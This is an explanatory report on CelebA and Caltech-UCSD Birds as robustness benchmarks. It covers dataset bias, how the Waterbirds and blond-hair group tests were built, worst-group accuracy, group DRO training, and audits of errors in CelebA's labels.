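# CelebA and Caltech-UCSD Birds as benchmarks for robustness: dataset bias, known flaws and the comparison of results

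## The two datasets and the problem of dataset bias

CelebA and Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) are two public collections of labelled photographs, the first of celebrity faces and the second of birds. Computer vision researchers use them to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to a category such as "blond" or "pelican". Both date from the first half of the 2010s, and their makers wanted to improve the recognition of facial features and bird species.

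Researchers now also use CelebA and CUB to test whether a classifier gets pictures right for the wrong reason. It may identify a duck by the water behind it, or judge hair colour by the person's gender. The two image tests used most often to catch this come from these datasets. CUB is also the standard test for models that first predict named features of a bird, such as wing colour, and then predict the species from them.

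These tests reflect an older concern about *dataset bias*, the systematic differences between a dataset and the world it should represent. A model can learn the peculiarities of its training pictures, and testing it on more pictures from the same dataset will not reveal the problem because the test pictures share them.

### Guessing where a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, illustrated the problem with a game called Name That Dataset, in which players see images from twelve popular object-recognition datasets and try to match them to their datasets. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, this would be nearly impossible, but most people in their own labs got more than 75% right. Torralba and Efros then trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates categories with flat boundaries, on 1,000 images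 from each dataset and tested it on 300 others from each. The best version was 39% accurate, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest training size they tried.

A classifier can tell some datasets apart simply because one contains city streets and another countryside, which is harmless. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets, and the classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, where chance was 20%. Caltech-101 favoured cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe often had small objects in front of them.

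In their second experiment, they measured how these differences affect performance by training a "car" classifier on one dataset and testing it on that dataset and on five others. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one (100 is perfect).

| Training dataset | Tested on itself | Mean over the other five | Drop |
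|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

A classifier's score on its own dataset was a poor guide to its score on others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 was nearly perfect on that dataset's own test but averaged only 26.7 on the other datasets, against 32.6 for the one trained on PASCAL VOC. The drop is a rough measure of bias because it also depends on how difficult the test sets are. In the same experiment with "person" as the target, the classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet scored higher on other datasets than on their own, because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy test sets. Bias also cannot be measured against the world itself because, as Torralba and Efros noted, the comparison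 would need a sample of the world, which would be another dataset.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from which pictures are included, and capture bias from how photographers frame things (most mugs in an image search had the handle on the right). Label bias arises when different people give the same thing different names. Negative-set bias, which bears directly on the subject of this report, concerns the pictures a dataset offers as examples of what the object is not. Boats sit on water in nearly every photograph, so a classifier can find boats by finding water unless the training set also has plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. Torralba and Efros raised this concern but left the experiment for later, and the bird test built from CUB comes close to being that experiment.

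### The same game with modern networks

Datasets grew much larger over the next decade, partly in the hope that scale and variety would remove the bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large datasets: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the web) and DataComp (captioned images from a general web crawl). They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each and tested it on images it had not seen. It identified the source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then added three more datasets and tested all 20 combinations of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and exceeded 80% in 16 of the 20. With all six datasets at once, accuracy was still 69.2%.

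Technical fingerprints, such as compression settings, do not explain the network's accuracy. When Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, accuracy fell, but it was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. Memorization does not explain the result either. When they drew three random samples from YFCC alone and labelled them as separate datasets, a network could memorize small training sets but scored about 33% on new images, which is chance. Unlike the samples in a random split, each real dataset has patterns across its images that distinguish it from the others.

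People can hardly see this bias. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy. So a researcher who finds nothing odd in a dataset has learned little about what a network will find there.

The results of 39% in 2011 and 84.7% in 2024 don't show how much worse dataset bias became, because the first task had twelve possible answers and the second had three. Liu and He's comparison of networks is cleaner because it uses the same three-way task throughout. AlexNet, a design from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Networks can easily pick up this kind of bias, and those designed a decade earlier could too.

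Being able to tell datasets apart does not prove that their differences do harm. Liu and He had only indirect evidence of harm, because their six datasets have no labels in common. They trained networks by contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match altered copies of the same image, and compared the losses. On each dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. Training on an equal mixture of all six, with the total number of images held fixed, gave the lowest average loss.

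That paper left it largely unclear what the networks had learned. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) partly answered this for the same three datasets. YFCC is heavily skewed towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, probably because it comes from a single photo-sharing site. CC and DataComp contain more advertisements, infographics and other digital graphics. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, possibly because its makers kept images that resembled ImageNet and so carried over some of that dataset's biases.

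Dataset bias in this sense differs from social bias, as Liu and He point out. A collection of indoor furniture photographs would be nearly free of social bias but still a very unrepresentative sample of the world. The two overlap in CelebA because the misleading cue in its best-known test is gender.

### CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong to train a system that describes faces. One network finds the face in a photograph, and a second judges attributes such as whether the person is smiling, wears glasses or has a pointy nose. Networks of that kind needed far more labelled faces than anyone had published. CelebA has over eight million attribute labels, and its makers reported that it was 20 times larger than the largest previous public face-attribute dataset.

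CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about twenty per person, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the download page of MMLAB, the laboratory that made it. Each image is labeled with 40 true/false attributes, including "blond hair" and "male", and the positions of five facial landmarks. The images come from the internet. MMLAB does not own them and permits only non-commercial research.

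CelebA's creators divided the dataset by person. In their own experiments, they used images of the first 8,000 people to train the networks, images of another 1,000 to train the final classifiers, and images of the last 1,000 for testing. Researchers now use an official split into training, validation and test images, which also keeps all images of a person in the same part. Otherwise, a model could score well on a test image by matching the face to a person in the training set and predicting that person's hair colour.

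The CelebA paper credits the labels to "a professional labeling company" and says nothing more about them. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that the dataset's makers never described the labeling procedure or estimated how consistent or accurate the values are. It is unknown how many people judged each face or what definition of "blond" they used. Assessing the quality of the labels therefore requires examining the images again.

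CelebA has a selection bias because its pictures show celebrities and were taken by professional photographers. Liu and colleagues knew this could matter, so they collected another 3,876 faces that ordinary people had photographed on their phones. Their system still beat rival face detectors on these pictures, but the test covered only finding faces, not labelling their attributes. They also noticed that some attributes, such as "attractive" and "heavy makeup", tend to occur together. These correlations help a model label more celebrity photographs, but they also mean that a label doesn't necessarily show that the model has detected the attribute itself.

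### Caltech-UCSD Birds

CUB is smaller than CelebA and much better documented. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) wanted to encourage work on subordinate categories, such as different species of bird. Telling one sparrow from another is a different problem from telling a bird from a car. Expert birdwatchers also struggle with it, and the methods popular at the time did badly on it. Because all birds have the same basic parts, the dataset would also suit methods that first locate a part, such as a beak or wing, and then compare it between birds.

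Caltech-UCSD Birds contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with roughly twice as many images per species as an earlier version from 2010. Its makers took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for each one, and had several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, check every image. Workers then drew a box around the bird and marked 15 body parts. Five workers marked each image, and the median click became the final position. Workers also answered 28 questions about the bird's appearance, which yield 312 true/false attributes, 15 of them for belly colour alone. Wah and colleagues warned at the outset that part and attribute annotations contain more error and personal judgement than species labels. They hoped that others would study how to combine the answers of several workers.

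The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 5,994 training and 5,794 test images for Caltech-UCSD Birds and describes the species as mostly North American. This split provides about 30 training photographs per species, very few for training a network from scratch.

In 2011, the makers' baseline identified only 10.3% of birds from the whole photograph and 17.3% when given the true positions of the body parts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. By 2020, an ordinary network got about 82% right. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure for a network trained as a comparison for models that first predict 112 of the bird attributes and then use them to predict the species.

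CUB has its own biases because it consists of pictures that people chose to upload to Flickr under a bird's name. The most important one for the robustness test is presumably the background, since people usually photograph birds in their habitats. CUB also includes an outline of each bird, so a researcher can cut the bird out and place it on a different background.

### Spurious correlations, groups and the worst-group score

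A *spurious correlation* is a link between a label and another feature, the *spurious attribute*, that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The link between ducks and water, for example, is real, but it is spurious because a duck on a lawn is still a duck, and a classifier that relies on the water will misclassify it.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) set out the test format that most later work on these two datasets follows. It used two image tasks and one text task. The Waterbirds images were made by pasting CUB birds onto new backgrounds. The model classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the model classifies whether a person is blond, and the spurious attribute is the "male" label.

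A *group* is the set of images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two values make four groups, which in CelebA are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. A *minority group* is one that breaks the correlation and is rare in training. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA, or 0.9%. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

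Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss (a number that grows as predictions get worse) over all *n* training images. If group *g* has *n_g* images, that average is also a weighted sum over the groups:

average loss = sum over *g* of (*n_g* / *n*) × (mean loss in group *g*)

Each group counts toward the average training loss in proportion to its size, so blond men have a weight of 0.009. On a test set with the same mix of groups, a model could misclassify every blond man, classify everyone else correctly, and still have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

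*Worst-group accuracy* ignores size. Write acc(*g*) for the share of test images in group *g* that the model classifies correctly. Then

worst-group accuracy = min over *g* of acc(*g*)

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 faces, with the number of correct answers in each cell:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 135 of 150 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Not blond | 418 of 440 (95%) | 396 of 400 (99%) |

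The model gets 953 faces right, an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Correcting all six mistakes on blond men would raise the average to 95.9%, a change that few readers of a results table would notice.

Real models behave much like the invented one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, by ERM in three ways: until it fitted the training data, with a strong penalty on large weights, and for a single pass through the data. The test accuracies, in percent, were as follows. (For Waterbirds they weighted the average to match the mix of groups in training.)

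| ERM training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the data | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

On CelebA, the three averages lie within 1.2 points of one another, while the worst-group scores spread over 16 points. The model with the best average does not have the best worst-group score. These networks are old, but with any network a small group contributes little to the average, so a high average can hide poor results on that group.

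The models in the first row classified at least 99.9% of the *training* images correctly in every group, including blond men and waterbirds on land. The low weight of these rare groups in the average therefore can't be the whole explanation, because by the end of training the models had fitted the rare images too. That fit did not carry over to new images, and only a test with the groups marked could reveal this.

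The worst-group score covers only the groups that researchers have defined. CelebA has 40 attributes, and the hair-colour task uses two of them. A classifier that fails on blond women in hats could still get a good worst-group score if few enough blond women wear hats.

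## Building the bird and hair-colour robustness tests

Neither CUB nor CelebA came with the four groups needed for a worst-group score. Sagawa and colleagues formed the hair-colour groups from two labels that CelebA already had. They had to make new images for the bird task, because CUB has no labels for the scenery and photos of birds in unusual settings, such as a pelican in a forest, are rare.

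### Pasting birds onto new backgrounds

The first step in building the bird test was to sort the 200 CUB species into waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are the seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and the waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species counts as a landbird. Later checks showed that some species were in the wrong class.

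Next, they cut each bird out of its photograph along the outline that CUB provides and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a dataset of photographs sorted by type of scene. The water backgrounds come from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". Every land background in Waterbirds is therefore a forest, so the test doesn't cover birds in other land settings, such as beaches or car parks.

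In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The other 5% of each class have the opposite background. The CUB test photographs became the Waterbirds test set, and a random fifth of the CUB training photographs became the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings. In these two sets, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

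Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of images in every group, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, give the same figures:

| Waterbirds group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
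| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The three totals add up to 11,788, the size of CUB, so each photograph appears exactly once. No photographed bird appears in front of both a lake and a forest, so comparing two groups also means comparing different birds. That should matter little with 642 birds in a group. But the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and a different sample of 56 could have been easier or harder to learn from.

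The validation and test sets are balanced only in their backgrounds. Waterbirds still make up just 22% of the test images.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because CUB is small. With the training proportions, the validation set would have had about 13 waterbirds on land, and one bird would have moved that group's accuracy by almost eight points, compared with 0.75 points for the 133 birds in the balanced set. The balance also gave them stable settings for comparing training methods. They warned that this is not typical of practice, where people usually split a validation set from the data they have, so it is as skewed as the training set. They expected tuning on such a set to be "more challenging and noisy".

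Le and colleagues also object that the Waterbirds validation and test sets have the same mix of groups, so tuning a method on the validation set reveals information about the test set that the training data doesn't contain. They suspect that Waterbirds scores overstate the performance of methods that rely on group labels in validation.

### Choosing two labels in CelebA

The hair-colour task needed no image editing, and Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official split. Chakraborty and colleagues give these counts, to which the percentages add each group's share of its column:

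| CelebA group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 (43.0%) | 9,767 (48.9%) |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 (41.7%) | 7,535 (37.7%) |
| Women, blond | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 (14.5%) | 2,480 (12.4%) |
| Men, blond | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men are equally rare in all three parts of CelebA. Their share could not be raised as it was for the rare groups of birds, because there was no way to produce more photographs of blond men. When blond men are the worst group, the CelebA score depends on only 180 pictures, so each one changes it by 0.56 percentage points. Those 180 pictures may show far fewer than 180 men, because CelebA has many pictures of each person.

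Some papers use a different split. Le and colleagues, for example, report 1,102 blond men in the training set and 285 in the test set, so it helps to check the counts before comparing scores.

The two tests also differ in how well the misleading cue predicts the label. In Waterbirds, labelling every image with a water background "waterbird" and every other image "landbird" would be right for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, labelling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would be right for only 55%, because most women in the dataset aren't blond. Labelling everyone "not blond" would be right for 85%. Gender is still informative, since 24% of the women in training are blond and only 2% of the men. But a network can't rely on gender alone, as it can on the background in Waterbirds. It is more likely to use gender when hair colour is unclear, and so label a man with light hair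 "not blond".

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "minority group" for both blond men and non-blond women in CelebA, since both go against the link between women and blond hair. Only blond men are rare, though, as non-blond women are the largest group in the training set.

The difference between the validation sets affects model tuning. A model that classified birds by background alone would get half of the Waterbirds validation images wrong, so a researcher could see the problem in the average accuracy. On CelebA, failure on blond men barely changes the average, so a researcher needs the group labels to notice it.

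Anyone who wants to run the Waterbirds test should download the finished images instead of rebuilding them. Sagawa and colleagues released the script that made the dataset, but they warn that rerunning it produces different images because the random choices differ. The script is meant for making variants, such as a test with other backgrounds or group sizes.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built these tests to study a training method called *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. Where ERM minimizes the average loss, group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

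group DRO objective = min over models of [ max over groups *g* of (mean loss in group *g*) ]

The word "distributionally" refers to the mix of groups that a model might be applied to after training. Suppose that mix could be anything, from all landbirds on land to all waterbirds on land. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mix consists entirely of the worst group. A model with a low loss on that group therefore has a low loss on every mix.

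The method needs a group label for every training image but not for new images, because the network never receives the label as an input.

A maximum over groups is awkward to train on directly. If the algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, it would keep jumping from one group to another, and Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight *q_g* for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and shifts them gradually:

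1. Draw a group at random, each with the same probability, and then draw an image from that group.
2. Compute the network's loss on the image and multiply the group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the image, as in ordinary training, but scale the adjustment by the group's weight.

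In practice they used batches of 128 images. In an invented example, four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each. One has a loss of 2.0 and the others have losses of 0.1. Liu and colleagues give *η* = 0.01 as the method's default in *Just Train Twice*. At that value, a single update barely changes the weights, but after 100 updates of every group at these losses, the high-loss group has a weight of 0.69 and the others have about 0.10 each. As the network improves on the high-loss group, that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

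Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest region. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof doesn't cover the networks they trained, and the evidence for those is experimental. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

### Why group DRO needed regularization

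Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with group DRO in the same three ways as with ERM. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent, with the ERM scores alongside for comparison:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the data | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
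| One pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

On CelebA, group DRO gained nothing when the network could fit every training image. The training loss was then close to zero in all four groups, so the average loss and the highest group loss were too. That left group DRO with nothing to correct, even if the network had memorized the blond men instead of learning to recognize their hair.

Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods performed similarly in this setting on all their datasets. That is true of their CelebA results, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 16.9 points better. Group DRO still improved considerably with stronger regularization, so their broader point that regularization matters holds, but it does not explain all of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds.

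Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One kind adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. The usual value for this network is *λ* = 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and to 1.0 for Waterbirds, 10,000 times the usual value. The other kind, early stopping, ends training sooner. They cut training from 50 passes through the data to one on CelebA, and from 300 to one on Waterbirds.

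Either measure prevents the network from classifying every training image correctly. Under ERM, it mostly misclassifies the rare ones, because those errors raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly in training, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. On CelebA the figures were 40.4% and 93.4%. Regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Regularization without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group.

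The cost in average accuracy was small. After one pass, group DRO averaged 91.8% on CelebA against 94.6% for ERM, and 93.2% on Waterbirds against 93.8%. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO even had the higher average, 96.6% against 95.7%. (The Waterbirds averages are again weighted to the training mix.)

In the code Sagawa and colleagues released, the sample commands for group DRO use the weak penalty and the full 50 or 300 passes, the settings that gave 41.1% on CelebA and 76.9% on Waterbirds. Someone who copies a command and scores the final network could wrongly conclude that group DRO doesn't work.

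### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, small groups carried over to new images less well than large ones. In Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss, so that the method minimized

max over *g* of [ mean loss in group *g* + *C* / √*n_g* ]

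where *n_g* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by validation. The added term doesn't depend on the network, but it changes which group counts as the worst. With *C* = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The network thus has to reach a much lower training loss on the rare birds before training turns to another group.

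This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points, to 87.8%. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images, and the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups. When the constant was too large, at *C* = 4, the small Waterbirds groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

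### How much of the gain came from group DRO

Group DRO has a simpler rival that uses the same information: draw equally often from every group and otherwise train as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, equal sampling and group DRO after a wider search over settings. For every method they tried three penalty strengths and kept the network from the pass with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO they also tried six values of *C*, at one penalty strength only so that it would not get too many extra attempts. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

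| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal sampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

On both tests, equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO was still ahead by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations for these worst-group scores of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 to 2.8 on CelebA, so the image tests are only modest evidence that group DRO is the better method. Their text task provided stronger evidence, since equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM there (64.8% against 66.4%) and group DRO reached 77.7%.

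Sagawa and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect that minimizing the worst-case loss would give different results from training with fixed weights. If the loss is convex, there is always some fixed weighting of the data for which the model with the best worst case also has the lowest weighted loss. For neural networks this can fail. For example, there might be two images and three possible models. The first model has a loss of 0 on one image and 1 on the other, the second has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both, which is the best worst case. Under any fixed weighting of the images, at least one of the first two models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects the third. The paper gives a counterexample of this kind, which proves that fixed weights can fail but not that they do on Waterbirds or CelebA.

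All of this assumes that the researcher knows the right groups. A second version of the CelebA experiment tested that assumption by replacing the "male" label with "wearing lipstick" and adding four labels with no special link to the problem: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Combined with hair colour, these five labels make 64 groups. Group DRO trained on those groups scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the "male" label and 37.8% for ERM. A rough stand-in for the spurious attribute therefore gave most of the gain, at least when it was as closely tied to gender as lipstick is.

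The scores of 91.4% and 88.9% became the reference point for later work. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues copied them as an expected upper bound for methods without group labels for the training images. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues exceeded the Waterbirds bound, reporting 92.5% with the same type of network and no human-made group labels at all. They guessed the groups from heatmaps of the pixels the network relied on, then retrained its last layer on validation images. On CelebA the same method reached 84.4%, below the 88.9% from 2020. The balanced Waterbirds validation set may have contributed to this difference, since it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

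## Checking the CelebA labels and what else varies with hair colour

Every score on the hair-colour task depends on two CelebA labels, "blond hair" and "male". If either label is wrong, the picture is in the wrong group. A few hundred such mistakes would hardly matter among the 66,874 men without blond hair in the training set, but could considerably change the group of 1,387 blond men.

CelebA's makers credited a labelling company but gave no details of its methods. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adult participants, but that does not show what counted as blond.

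### Whether people agree on who is blond

Wu and colleagues first tested how consistently people can apply the 40 labels. Two annotators separately labelled 1,000 random CelebA images, seeing only the cropped face. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they disagreed on about half the images, the rate expected if both had guessed at random.

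The annotators disagreed about "male" on 23 images and about "blond hair" on 101, so blond hair fell short of the 95% mark for agreement. Some disagreements came from loose definitions. All three about eyeglasses involved glasses pushed up onto the head, which a written rule would settle. A rule for blond would be harder to write because blond shades into brown, and the annotators disagreed about brown hair on 284 images.

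The 101 disagreements are also worse than they look, because most people in CelebA are clearly not blond. CelebA's own labels make about 15% of the people blond. Two annotators who each picked 15% of the images at random would disagree on about 254 of the 1,000, so the real annotators had 40% as many disagreements as chance would produce. For "male" the figure is about 5%. (This calculation assumes that the annotators used each label about as often as CelebA does.)

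### Copies of the same picture with different labels

The second test used CelebA's own labels. The same photograph often appears on several websites with different brightness or other edits, and CelebA contains many such copies. Wu and colleagues used face-recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same person, then checked them by eye. This gave them 5,068 pairs showing the same face in the same pose. Both pictures in a pair should have the same labels, but the "blond" label differed in 112 pairs and the "male" label in 12.

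These counts also need a correction for chance, since two random labels agree more often when one value is rare. Wu and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = *N_differ* / [2*p*(1 − *p*) × *N_pairs*]

where *N_differ* is the number of pairs whose labels differ, *N_pairs* is the number of pairs and *p* is the share of images with the label "true". The factor 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that two random labels differ. A result of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means that the labels are no better than random. (The paper describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but its published values fit only the number expected to differ.)

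For blond hair, *p* is 0.158, so random labels would differ in about 1,352 of the pairs. Dividing 112 by 1,352 gives an inconsistency of 0.083. "Male" has the lowest inconsistency, at 0.005, and "pointy nose" has the highest of any facial attribute, at 0.425.

CelebA's labels for two copies of the same photo agree much better than the two annotators did. The most extreme case is high cheekbones, where the labels' inconsistency was only 0.136 even though the annotators' agreement was no better than chance. Perhaps the same person labelled both copies, or the labelling company had a rule that outsiders can't reconstruct. A network could learn such a rule and predict the label well even if the label doesn't mean what a reader would expect.

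Comparing the copies also can't reveal mistakes that occur on both. To find these, someone has to decide what the right label is.

### How many labels are wrong

Wu and colleagues did this for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute they drew at least 500 images labelled true and 500 labelled false. Two people labelled every image and then discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer. The table combines the three tests for the attributes that matter most here:

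| Attribute | Annotators disagree (of 1,000) | Copies differ (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency | Wrong when "true" | Wrong when "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 | not audited | not audited |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Grey hair | 37 | 49 | 0.096 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing hat | 14 | 12 | 0.045 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
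| No beard | 34 | 119 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 | not audited | not audited |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 | not audited | not audited |

(The paper's abstract has the two error rates for the open mouth the wrong way round.)

Consistent labels can still be wrong. The copies rarely differed on baldness, and the annotators rarely disagreed about it, but 43% of the people labelled bald were not bald by the auditors' standard. Almost nobody labelled "not bald" was bald. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier check by Terhörst and colleagues (2021), in which three people examined 50 positive and 50 negative labels for each attribute and found most of the mistakes among the positive ones.

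This is a concern for the group of blond men, which is even smaller in CelebA than the group of bald people. When a category is rare, mislabelling a small share of the other images can make a large share of the category wrong. Rarity doesn't always make a label unreliable, though. Hats are about as rare as baldness, and only 5.8% of the hat labels were wrong.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the audit itself. The auditors saw cropped faces, while the original labellers may have seen whole photographs, so the label for a necklace below the edge of the crop was counted as a mistake. Hair-colour labels could have the same problem if long hair falls outside the crop.

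### What happened when the researchers corrected a label

Wu and colleagues corrected one attribute, "mouth slightly open", across the whole dataset to find out how wrong labels affect a network. They labelled the test images by hand and trained several classifiers on different samples of them. When the classifiers all gave a new image the same label, the researchers accepted it after checking a sample of such labels by hand. They labelled some of the other images themselves and repeated the process on the rest. In all, they labelled 60,858 images by hand, 30% of the dataset.

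The share of people with an open mouth rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. The researchers also dropped 166 unusable images and gave 797 others a new value, "information not visible", for cases such as a microphone in front of the mouth.

They then trained four types of network on the old and the new labels. These are the ranges of test accuracy across the four:

| Labels used in training | Labels used in testing | Accuracy |
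|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 93.95–94.16% |
| Original | Corrected | 85.17–85.98% |
| Corrected | Original | 85.27–86.13% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 95.15–95.49% |

The networks trained on the original labels were 94% accurate when tested against those labels, but about 85% accurate against the corrected ones. They had learned the labellers' habits as well as the appearance of an open mouth, and both raised their scores on the original test. For one of the four networks, the researchers also averaged heatmaps of the areas it relied on. The map centred on the mouth after training on the corrected labels, but had no clear focus there after training on the original ones.

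Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting only the test labels is counterproductive, because accuracy drops. That seems the wrong conclusion for someone who wants to judge a network, because if the corrected labels are better, the lower score is a better measure of the network's performance.

The gain from 94% to 95% is weaker evidence than the nine-point gap, because classifiers trained on the test images helped label the training images. Some information about the test set may have reached the networks through those labels.

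Estimates of the total number of errors in CelebA vary widely. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022) estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. They conclude that classifiers do badly on many attributes because of poor labelling, not because the attributes are hard to see. They also conclude that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification, where one category, such as blond men, is much rarer than another.

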